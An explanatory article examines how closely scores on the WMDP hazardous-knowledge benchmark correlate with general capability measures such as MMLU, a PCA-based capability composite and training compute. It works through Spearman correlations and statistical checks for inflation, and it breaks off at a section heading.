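# How closely dangerous-knowledge test scores track the general capability of AI models

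## What the tests ask and what they are compared with

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text from very large collections of documents, and they pick up facts from most fields of science and engineering as they do. Some of those facts could help a person build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and outside researchers test for such knowledge in several ways. The method that takes the fewest resources is a hazard-knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions on knowledge that is useful for such attacks or closely related to it. A model's accuracy on the benchmark is its hazard score, and a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

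When a new model scores higher than its predecessor on a dangerous-knowledge test, the result is hard to interpret. The new model very likely scores higher on law, algebra and European history too, since developers rarely release a successor that knows less. The higher score may therefore reflect only an improvement in general capability.

Low scores raise the same difficulty. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new model, Beam, scored 62.4% on the chemistry part of a widely used hazard benchmark, against 78.2% for GLM-5.3, the best model in the comparison. The report describes Beam's capabilities in this area as limited. Beam may know little about chemical weapons, or it may be weaker than GLM-5.3 at chemistry in general or at exams of any kind, and the two scores do not show which. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), an evaluation of models for scientific work, takes the lowest scores on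 the same benchmark as a sign of "reduced potential for misuse". The lowest scorers were two specialised science models, Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE, and the highest were OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the ranking looks much like one of general ability. The main exception is Galactica-120B, an older model that Meta trained on scientific papers. It came third, which suggests that training data matter as well as general strength.

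### The WMDP benchmark

Both evaluations used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), as does most of the research on this question. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants wrote the dataset at a cost of more than $200,000. It came out in March 2024, when AI companies kept their own tests of dangerous capability private and aimed them at a few specific scenarios. The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and wrote questions that might come up at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

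The version of the WMDP benchmark that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a paper on making models withhold selected knowledge, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Some sources, including the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, give a larger total of 4,157. That total comes from an earlier version with 1,520 biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry questions, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

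Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The usual procedure gives the model the question and options without worked examples, and takes the letter from A to D with the highest probability as its answer. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that would refuse in conversation still assigns a probability to each letter, so the score mostly reflects the model's knowledge and very little of what it would tell a user. The chemistry part has 408 questions, so each is worth about a quarter of a percentage point. In the Beam comparison, GLM-5.3 finished 0.7 points ahead of the previous version, GLM-5.2, a difference of about three questions, while Beam trailed GLM-5.3 by more than sixty questions.

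### Why overlap with ordinary science is likely from the start

A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself serve as a manual. To avoid that, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general textbook science at the bottom and working knowledge of weapons at the top. They took their questions from the middle level, asking about precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge they were worried about.

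Precursor questions cover earlier steps towards a dangerous capability, such as studying published research on enhanced pathogens before trying to make a new one. Neighbour questions are clearest in chemistry, where a topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to very sensitive, and the writers kept their questions near the boundary between the two. Component questions are mainly in cybersecurity, where an attack tool has several parts and a question can cover just one. The team then dropped every question that a domain expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts review each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

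This filtering also changes what the test measures, because it removes questions that only a weapons specialist could answer and leaves many that a well-read biologist or an experienced programmer could. In the earlier version, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions fall under "general knowledge", meaning the basic science of the materials concerned. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 295 are "background knowledge", and another 1,090, almost half, test whether a model can read assembly code, program functions or network packets. Any model that is good with code should do well on those, even if it knows little about attacks.

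The sources of the questions have the same effect. Li and colleagues wrote many of the biology questions from open-access papers, and they concede that models have probably seen those papers in training. Pan and Wang similarly observe that the material in WMDP overlaps substantially with what models learn in ordinary training. They could therefore test the removal of that knowledge without extra training, whereas for a benchmark about fictional authors they first had to teach models the facts.

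Li and colleagues checked whether their proxy tracks more sensitive knowledge. They gave two open models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too hazardous to publish, and both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the withheld ones. It is weaker evidence that either set measures something other than general knowledge of biology, since a model with good general knowledge would also score about the same on both.

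### What a score means

The benchmark's designers argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A high score does not show that a model is unsafe, because the model may still be unable to combine facts into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The designers suggest that models scoring above some threshold go on to fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts.

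They also list other limits. A model that has memorised a sentence from a paper can do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the paper. The test does not show whether a model would share its knowledge in a helpful and timely way. The questions are fixed while threats change, and a developer who relied on WMDP alone might get a false sense of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise notes that the chemistry questions do not show whether a model would assist anyone in conversation. Later benchmarks have been presented as less narrow. *SciHazard* (2026), for example, uses realistic misuse scenarios across 12 disciplines in place of what it calls "isolated knowledge recall".

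Even a low score does not firmly establish that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know more than its answers reveal, so they also looked for traces of the knowledge in the internal activity of the models they altered. They note too that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so part of a low score can come from the format. For an unaltered model, though, the simplest explanation of a low hazard score is that the model is small or weak. The score alone cannot distinguish such a model from the strong model without dangerous knowledge that a safety evaluator would like to find.

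### General benchmarks and training compute

To separate the two cases, an evaluator needs a second measurement of the same models that has nothing to do with weapons. Some evaluations already include one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the 1,273 WMDP biology questions as a proxy for dual-use risk and also plots the models' safety scores in biological scenarios against their overall capability. For the second measurement, researchers have used general benchmarks and training compute.

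The best-known general benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and computer science. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. The questions range from elementary school to professional level, and the test set has roughly 14,000 of them. When MMLU appeared, most models scored close to chance, but the largest GPT-3 model beat chance by almost 20 points on average. Li and colleagues later measured 83.4% for GPT-4.

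MMLU and WMDP are similar in format and subject matter. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, describes MMLU as having established the multiple-choice pattern and lists WMDP, which covers hazardous content, among the tests that extend it. MMLU also has sections on virology, college biology and computer security, which overlap with WMDP's subjects. Comparing a model's WMDP biology score with its MMLU score is therefore partly a comparison of two biology tests.

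One remedy is to combine the results of many general benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* with 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of everyday physical common sense. The MMLU, WMDP and *Safetywashing* papers are not independent of each other, because Dan Hendrycks is the first author of the MMLU paper and the last author of the other two.

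Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Developers do not always publish it. Where they did not, Ren and colleagues estimated it with a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

Tokens are the word fragments a model is trained on, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (7 × 10⁹), or about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Ren and colleagues found or estimated the training compute for 21 of their 26 chat models.

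Compute has a clear advantage as a yardstick because it is an input to training, so it cannot share questions, format or subject matter with WMDP. If hazard scores rise with compute, similarity between two tests cannot be the reason. Compute is a cruder measure in other respects, because the formula does not include the content of the tokens or any further training a developer adds later.

### Comparing two rankings

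The usual way to compare a hazard score with either yardstick is the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same models, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Three models from the WMDP paper serve as an example. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are open models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out. The scores are percentages on the earlier, 4,157-question version of WMDP and on MMLU.

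| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 52.4 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 72.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 83.4 | 58.2 |

The correlation between two columns is calculated from the models' ranks, not their scores. For n models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. GPT-4 is first, Yi-34B second and Zephyr-7B third in every column, so every d is zero and the correlation between any two columns is 1. If Yi-34B had beaten GPT-4 on the hazard test only, the two would have swapped places there, Σd² would be 2, and the hazard test's correlation with any other column would be 0.5. If the three models ranked in the opposite order on the hazard test and MMLU, the correlation between those tests would be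 −1.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly by chance one time in six, and a serious estimate needs dozens of models. Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the differences. From Zephyr-7B to GPT-4, accuracy rose by 24.9 points on MMLU as a whole and by 8.9 on WMDP cybersecurity, but the correlation between the two is still 1. A high correlation therefore means that hazard scores and capability rise together, but it doesn't show how fast one rises relative to the other. With ranks, however, researchers don't have to assume a particular curve relating accuracy to training compute. This is useful because compute varies by factors of hundreds or thousands between models, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

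### Two claims

Researchers use these correlations to support two different claims. The first is that hazard rises with scale by default, meaning that if developers take no special measures, a larger and more capable model will know more that is useful to an attacker. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion from WMDP scores, which they found correlate strongly with both capability and compute. The second is that hazard-knowledge tests mostly re-measure general capability, so an evaluator could largely predict a model's WMDP score from its MMLU score.

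Both claims could be true. If they are, the case for the first changes, because rising WMDP scores would then mainly show that models are getting better at science exams. To infer rising hazard from those scores, one must also assume that general competence in biology, chemistry and programming itself helps an attacker. That assumption is plausible, but a multiple-choice test cannot establish it.

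Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety, and they conclude that WMDP is not prone to it. They count a higher WMDP score as worse for safety, which makes their correlations negative, and a developer cannot advertise a larger model as safer on a test where larger models look worse. This argument is sound, but it does not address the second claim, because a strong negative correlation makes one score as predictable from the other as a strong positive one does.

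A set of models whose hazard scores depart from what their general ability predicts would count against the second claim. The size of that departure is a model's residual hazard score. Beam's 62.4% in chemistry would be informative if models of similar general ability usually scored around 75%, but almost uninformative if they usually scored around 62%.

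## Computing the correlation

To measure how far a hazard score departs from what a model's general ability predicts, an evaluator first needs a number for that ability. The simplest choice is the score on one general benchmark, such as MMLU. The few models in the WMDP paper show why that choice is unreliable.

### A correlation worked by hand

Li and colleagues tested three open chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, before trying to remove their hazardous knowledge. They also tested GPT-4 as an upper bound. The table below gives the results, with ranks in brackets. One of the tests, MT-Bench, has 80 multi-turn questions, and another language model grades the answers. GPT-4's two WMDP scores come from an earlier version of the benchmark than the other models' WMDP scores.

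| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.4 (1) | 9.13 (1) | 81.6 (1) | 51.8 (1 or 2) |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 (2) | 7.65 (3) | 75.3 (2) | 49.7 (3) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 (3) | 8.30 (2) | 74.8 (3) | 52.0 (2 or 1) |
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 (4) | 7.33 (4) | 63.7 (4) | 44.0 (4) |

The mix of versions casts doubt on only one placing, first place in cybersecurity, where GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B are 0.2 points apart. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored 1.1 and 3.9 points higher on the later cybersecurity questions, so GPT-4 would probably have come first on those too. In biology, GPT-4 leads by more than six points, while the change of version moved the scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B by less than two.

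In biology the four models have the same order as on MMLU, so the Spearman correlation is 1. In cybersecurity, with GPT-4 placed first, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B trade places. Each is one rank away from its MMLU position, so Σd² is 2, and with n = 4 the formula gives

1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

If Mixtral-8x7B really did beat GPT-4, the rank differences are 1, 1 and 2, Σd² is 6, and the correlation falls by half to 0.4. One doubtful ranking has this much effect because the comparison includes only four models.

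The choice of general-ability test matters just as much, because it determines whether biology or cybersecurity knowledge follows general ability more closely. Mixtral-8x7B scores higher than Yi-34B on MT-Bench, so using that test lowers the biology correlation to 0.8 and raises the cybersecurity correlation (with GPT-4 first) to 1. The biology ranking is also fragile, since Yi-34B leads Mixtral-8x7B by half a point, or about six of the 1,273 questions.

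### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues used 12 general benchmarks instead of a single one. Four test everyday common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA) and two test mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH). Three consist of exam questions, with MMLU covering many subjects, MedQA covering medicine and ARC Challenge covering science. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. None of them tests programming, and most have nothing to do with biology or chemistry.

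Ren and colleagues put the results in a table B with one row for each of m models and one column for each of b benchmarks, so Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. They then standardise each column by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each column then has mean 0 and variance 1, and a value of +1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the mean. Without this step, a benchmark on which models range from 5% to 80% would outweigh one on which they range from 70% to 90%.

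The next step uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of condensing many columns of numbers into a few. With only two benchmarks, each model is a dot on a graph with one benchmark on each axis. If models that do well on one also do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud that runs diagonally upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along a line through the middle of the cloud in that direction condenses its two scores into one number, and its distance from the line is the information lost. The calculation is the same with 12 benchmarks.

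In symbols, the first principal component, PC₁, is a list of 12 weights, w₁ to w₁₂, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one that spreads the models out most when each model's standardised scores are multiplied by the weights and added together. That weighted sum is the model's capability score:

Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

In the abstract of their paper at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues describe the component as "the direction in benchmark-performance-space which explains most variation in model performance".

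The weights come from the 12 × 12 matrix of correlations between the benchmarks. PC₁ is the matrix's leading eigenvector, which means that multiplying these weights by the matrix only scales them, and by the largest factor of any eigenvector. That factor, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the models along PC₁. Standard PCA uses Pearson correlations, but Ren and colleagues report computing Spearman correlations as an intermediate step. Using ranks probably reduces the influence of models with extreme scores, and the sample has at least one such model.

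The 12 standardised columns have a total variance of 12. PC₁ accounted for 78.3% of it among base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 70.8% among chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. If the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, any one direction would account for one twelfth of the variance, or about 8%.

A simplified case shows where a figure like 70.8% comes from. Suppose every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r. The first component would then account for a share of

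(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

of the variance. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a mean correlation of 67.5% (that is, 0.675) between their capability benchmarks. With r = 0.675 and b = 12 the formula gives 70.2%, almost exactly the reported share. The two published numbers are therefore close to being the same fact. The first component is large because the 12 tests tend to agree on which models are better, and it would be large for any set of tests that agreed this well, whatever they measured.

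A plain average of the standardised scores would be simpler than PCA. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the findings of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked why they had not used one. Co-author adamk (a forum name) replied that PCA gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models better, and suspected that an average would lead to very similar results. The published figures support that guess. In PCA on standardised columns, a benchmark's weight is proportional to its correlation with the component, and for chat models 11 of the 12 correlations lie between 80% and 90%. Only MATH, at 61.5%, counts for noticeably less.

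The weights are nearly equal, at about 0.29 each, so a model one standard deviation above the mean on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The highest-scoring chat model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, has 4.85, or roughly 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on a typical benchmark. The lowest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, has −7.56, more than two standard deviations below.

| Chat model | Parameters (billions) | Capability score |
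|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 70 | 4.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 8 × 7 | 3.35 |
| Falcon 180B Chat | 180 | 2.59 |
| Yi 34B Chat | 34 | 1.73 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 70 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 8 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B Chat | 32 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B Chat | 72 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 7 | −1.86 |

Mixtral 8x7B scores well above Yi 34B here, as it did on MT-Bench. Yi leads on MMLU but not on most of the other tests. Size doesn't reliably predict scores either. Llama-3 8B nearly matches Llama-2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter chat model scores slightly below its 32-billion one. Among Qwen's base models, though, each larger model scored higher.

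A score of zero is the average of the models in the table, so adding or removing models shifts every score. Base and chat models went through separate runs, so a base model's 2.0 does not mean the same as a chat model's 2.0.

### The models in the sample

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and 26 chat models. All are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, and they range from 0.5 billion parameters (the smallest Qwen) to 180 billion (the largest Falcon). They come from eight developers, and eight of the models in each group are Qwen models. The paper appeared in July 2024, so the sample includes no models released after that.

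The main analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, because several of the tests need the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which are hard to get from closed models. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues recomputed the capability scores with GPT-4o included, which meant dropping BBH and LAMBADA from the 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open chat model. The appendix gives no hazard scores for GPT-4o, however, so the WMDP correlations cover only open models and omit the strongest systems of the period.

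### The two correlations and their sign

With a capability score for each model, the rest is the rank comparison already described. Ren and colleagues compute two figures for each safety benchmark:

Capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation across models (capability score, benchmark score)

Compute correlation = Spearman correlation across models (training FLOP, benchmark score)

The training FLOP numbers were published figures from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI where these existed, and otherwise estimates calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Together these covered 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, the Spearman correlation between capability score and training compute was 96.5%, so the capability score, which uses only test results, ranks the base models almost exactly as training compute does.

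Ren and colleagues invert WMDP accuracy so that a higher score means a safer model. They report a correlation of −87.5% between capability and this inverted score for biology. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of a Spearman correlation but not its size, so the correlation between capability and accuracy on the hazardous biology questions is +87.5%.

### The results for WMDP

The table keeps the paper's signs.

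| Part of WMDP | Chat models, capability | Chat models, compute | Base models, capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |
| All questions | −88.6% | not given | −90.6% |

The typical gap between a model's two ranks can be estimated by solving the Spearman formula for Σd². For 26 models without ties, a correlation of 0.875 corresponds to a Σd² of about 366, or an average squared difference of 14. The typical gap between a chat model's capability rank and its biology rank is therefore a little under four places out of 26. For chemistry, it is about four and a half. If the two rankings were unrelated, the typical gap would be between ten and eleven places. An evaluator who knew only a chat model's capability rank could place it fairly well on WMDP, but the errors would be large enough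 to confuse neighbouring models.

Training compute, which shares no questions with WMDP, correlates with WMDP scores about as strongly as the capability score does, and slightly more strongly in biology. The 3.6-point difference is too small to interpret, partly because the compute correlations use up to five fewer models.

The composite predicts how models rank on the cybersecurity part nearly as well as it predicts how they rank on the biology part. Shared subject matter can't explain much of this. Almost half of the cybersecurity part tests reading code or network packets, but the 12 benchmarks include no programming test, and MMLU's few computing subjects are a small share of that one benchmark. A better explanation is that both the composite and the cybersecurity scores depend on model scale.

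Base models show stronger correlations than chat models in all three subjects, with a gap of almost ten points in chemistry. The training that turns a base model into a chat model plausibly explains the difference, because it varies between developers and changes test scores in ways that have little to do with how much the model learned beforehand. In the general benchmarks, one component also accounts for less of the variance among chat models than among base models. But chemistry is the smallest part of WMDP, and a shorter test gives noisier rankings, so some of the chemistry gap could be chance.

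### How high is high

A correlation of 87.5% is hard to interpret alone because general benchmarks also correlate with one another. Ren and colleagues offer three points of comparison. Among chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks have a mean correlation of 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams built to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Finally, Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

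The figures for all three WMDP subjects are far above 67.5%. Those for biology and cybersecurity are also above the SAT–ACT figure, and chemistry's is just below it. But 67.5% is a lenient comparison, because it measures how well two single benchmarks agree, while the WMDP figures measure agreement with a composite of 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark has quirks, and many of these cancel out in a composite, so a benchmark will normally agree better with the composite than with any one of its parts.

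It is fairer to compare WMDP's correlation with each general benchmark's correlation with the same composite, which Ren and colleagues also report. The table lists these correlations alongside WMDP's, whose sign is reversed here so that it refers to accuracy. Two tests in the table, GPQA (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry) and QuALITY (reading long passages), are in the paper but not in the composite.

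| Benchmark | In the composite? | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | yes | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| PIQA | yes | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| QuALITY | no | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| Winogrande | yes | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| **WMDP, all questions** | no | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| COPA | yes | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| LogiQA | yes | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| HellaSwag | yes | 84.9% | 93.7% |
| ARC Challenge | yes | 83.8% | 95.5% |
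| MMLU | yes | 83.2% | 93.1% |
| GSM8K | yes | 80.7% | 86.6% |
| LAMBADA | yes | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| BBH | yes | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| GPQA | no | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| MATH | yes | 61.5% | 84.4% |

The 12 component benchmarks correlate with general capability at an average of 83.0% for chat models and 87.6% for base models. WMDP's correlation is above both averages, even though each component has a small advantage from being part of the composite. Among chat models, WMDP tracks general capability more closely than MMLU or GPQA, an academic science test, and almost as closely as MedQA. Its correlation alone would not distinguish it from the other benchmarks.

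Small differences in the list mean little. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval around a correlation of 87.5% runs from about 73% to about 94%. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but models from one family are not, which is one of several reasons the figures may be inflated.

The method can produce low correlations. CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, had a capabilities correlation of 28.5% and a compute correlation of 2.8% among the same chat models. The method could therefore have shown a weak link between WMDP scores and general ability if there had been one.

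### Slope as well as correlation

A rank correlation does not measure how steeply one score rises with the other. Ren and colleagues' diagram of their method shows the worrying benchmarks as having both a high correlation with capability and a high slope. In the comments on the post by adamk and colleagues, nostalgebraist asked what "slope" meant there, since the paper's methods section does not define it.

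If it means the slope of a fitted straight line, nostalgebraist argued, then it is closely tied to the correlation. For ordinary correlation the relation is

slope = r × (spread of the benchmark score / spread of the capability score)

The capability score has the same spread whichever benchmark is under study. (Nostalgebraist guessed a standard deviation of one, and the published chat scores have one of about three, but the argument holds either way.) So once the correlation is known, the slope, which measures how much a benchmark score rises when capability rises, adds only how widely models differ on the benchmark. That is worth knowing, because no company will advertise a tiny gain, however well capability explains it. But the paper could have reported that spread directly, or reported only the slope.

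In reply, adamk largely agreed, saying the team had not thought closely about whether slopes would work better than correlations and had focused on correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks. adamk added that when models of very different ability score nearly alike on a benchmark, a targeted safety method would usually raise scores more than extra capability does, so capability gains would not hide its effect. This does not always hold, and scores can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality.

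The paper mentions slope outside the diagram too, which Adamk missed. It gives slopes for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models), and describes the slopes of two ethics benchmarks as high and low. It gives none for WMDP.

The missing slopes would show how much scores in each subject rise with MMLU. Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4, for example, ranked in the same order on MMLU and on every part of the earlier version of WMDP, but a straight line fitted through the three points rises by about 6.5 points in biology for every 10 points on MMLU, 6.3 in chemistry and only 3.5 in cybersecurity. Biology knowledge, as measured by these questions, therefore rose almost twice as fast as cybersecurity knowledge.

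The slope is also needed to calculate a residual hazard score in percentage points, because a rank correlation does not predict an accuracy. On the biology line, a model with Yi-34B's 72.9% on MMLU should score 75.3%, and Yi-34B scored 76.3%, a residual of one point. That residual carries almost no information because the line was fitted to only three models, including Yi-34B itself. A useful residual would need a line fitted to dozens of models and an estimate of how far models usually fall from it.

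Another commenter, shash42, raised the more basic concern that the correlations describe the models developers happened to build and may reveal little about the benchmark itself. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation could reverse, because those models would then score lowest on the hazardous questions. A researcher could also deliberately shift the result by choosing models with that knowledge removed.

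Adamk accepted that the correlations depend on which models and general benchmarks are used, and that they should not be read as showing a causal link. In adamk's view, the method makes most sense within a class of models that share a training recipe, so the paper separates base models from chat models. The paper does not claim that a correlation found in one set of models will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques.

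## Checking whether the figure is inflated

Across the 26 chat models, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions has a correlation of 0.875 with the capability score, on a scale from −1 to 1. Several features of the data could inflate this figure: a very wide spread of models, a small sample of closely related models, subject matter shared by both measures, and questions that reward exam technique. Published data allow at least a rough check of each.

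### The range of models

Qwen's chat models alone range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Models that far apart in size score differently on almost any test, so a sample that includes both extremes produces a high correlation between almost any two tests.

Twelve of the 26 chat models have capability scores below −0.6, and none of the twelve has more than 14 billion parameters. A test that placed those twelve below the other fourteen but otherwise ranked models at random would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the capability score. A test that sorted the models into a weak, a middle and a strong third, with a random order inside each third, would average 0.89, slightly above the 0.875 observed for biology. The biology figure could therefore come entirely from agreement about which models are weak, middling and strong, so it does not by itself show that WMDP scores track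 general ability among models of similar strength.

A wide range of release dates can raise the correlation between benchmarks, just as a wide range of model sizes can. Epoch AI describes this effect in an analysis of its own collection of benchmark results. The collection includes METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart rank similarly on almost any test, which raises the benchmark's correlation with others that span as many years. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks can rank the models differently.

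The same analysis gives a baseline for how well unrelated tests agree. Epoch AI took benchmarks that each shared at least five models with every other and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's summary post confirms this order.) The benchmarks' correlations with Epoch AI's own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, although every benchmark is also an input to the index. By that standard, a correlation of 0.875 between WMDP biology and a composite is ordinary.

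In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the effect of release dates from the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's deviation from the line. The trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and left a mean correlation between benchmarks of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that average seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five benchmarks, the 90% share implies a mean correlation of about 0.87 before the adjustment. The trend therefore added between 0.11 and 0.16 to the mean correlation, and most of the correlation remained without it.

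Ren and colleagues' chat models all came out within about a year, so release date matters less than size in their sample. Recomputing WMDP's correlation among models of similar size, such as 7 to 14 billion parameters, would directly check whether size inflates it. Ren and colleagues report the correlation only for the full set of chat models and the full set of base models.

### Few models from few families

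The rough 95% interval around the biology figure comes from Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.875, z is 1.354. The standard error of z for a rank correlation is approximately √(1.06 / (n − 3)), which is 0.215 for 26 models. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.933 to 1.775, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.73 to 0.94.

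The true interval is wider because the models are related. Eight of the 26 are versions of Qwen 1.5, which one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. Ranking these eight by capability score or by parameter count gives the same order, except that the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models are swapped (a correlation of 0.98). Any test on which larger Qwen models do better will therefore rank about a third of the sample in nearly the same order as the capability score does.

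The 26 models come from eight developers. If the sample held only eight independent data points, the same formula would give an interval from 0.42 to 0.98. That interval is too wide, since two models from one developer are not copies of each other, but the true uncertainty lies somewhere between the two intervals. One check is to leave out one developer at a time and see how much the correlation changes.

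A larger sample does not automatically solve the problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, but the leaderboard's models had only 64 distinct architectures. Kearns also doubts that language models form a statistical population, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests and the population changes quickly. Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on the last and train on overlapping text from the internet, so models may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the skill a test is supposed to measure.

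### Overlapping subject matter

Two of the 12 benchmarks in the capability score, MMLU and MedQA, cover some of the same topics as WMDP. The obvious check is to recompute the correlation without them.

Ren and colleagues do not report that recalculation, but their other figures limit how much it could change. Suppose every pair of the 12 benchmarks correlated at the average of 0.675. A composite of the remaining ten would then correlate with the full composite at about 0.996. Two measures that similar cannot relate very differently to a third. The lowest possible correlation between WMDP biology and the ten-benchmark composite is

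0.875 × 0.996 − √((1 − 0.875²)(1 − 0.996²)) ≈ 0.83

This calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. Even so, content shared with MMLU and MedQA can explain only a few hundredths of the 0.875 correlation. The 0.911 correlation with training compute supports the same conclusion.

Shared content matters more when a test is compared with a single benchmark. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted one general factor to a set of leaderboard benchmarks and found that it described the data well. MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K still correlated more than the factor predicted, which the paper attributes to MMLU's science and mathematics questions. WMDP biology and MMLU's biology sections would probably show a similar extra correlation. The 0.11 gap between Epoch AI's two category medians is a rough estimate of how much a common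 subject adds to the correlation.

### Answering without the knowledge

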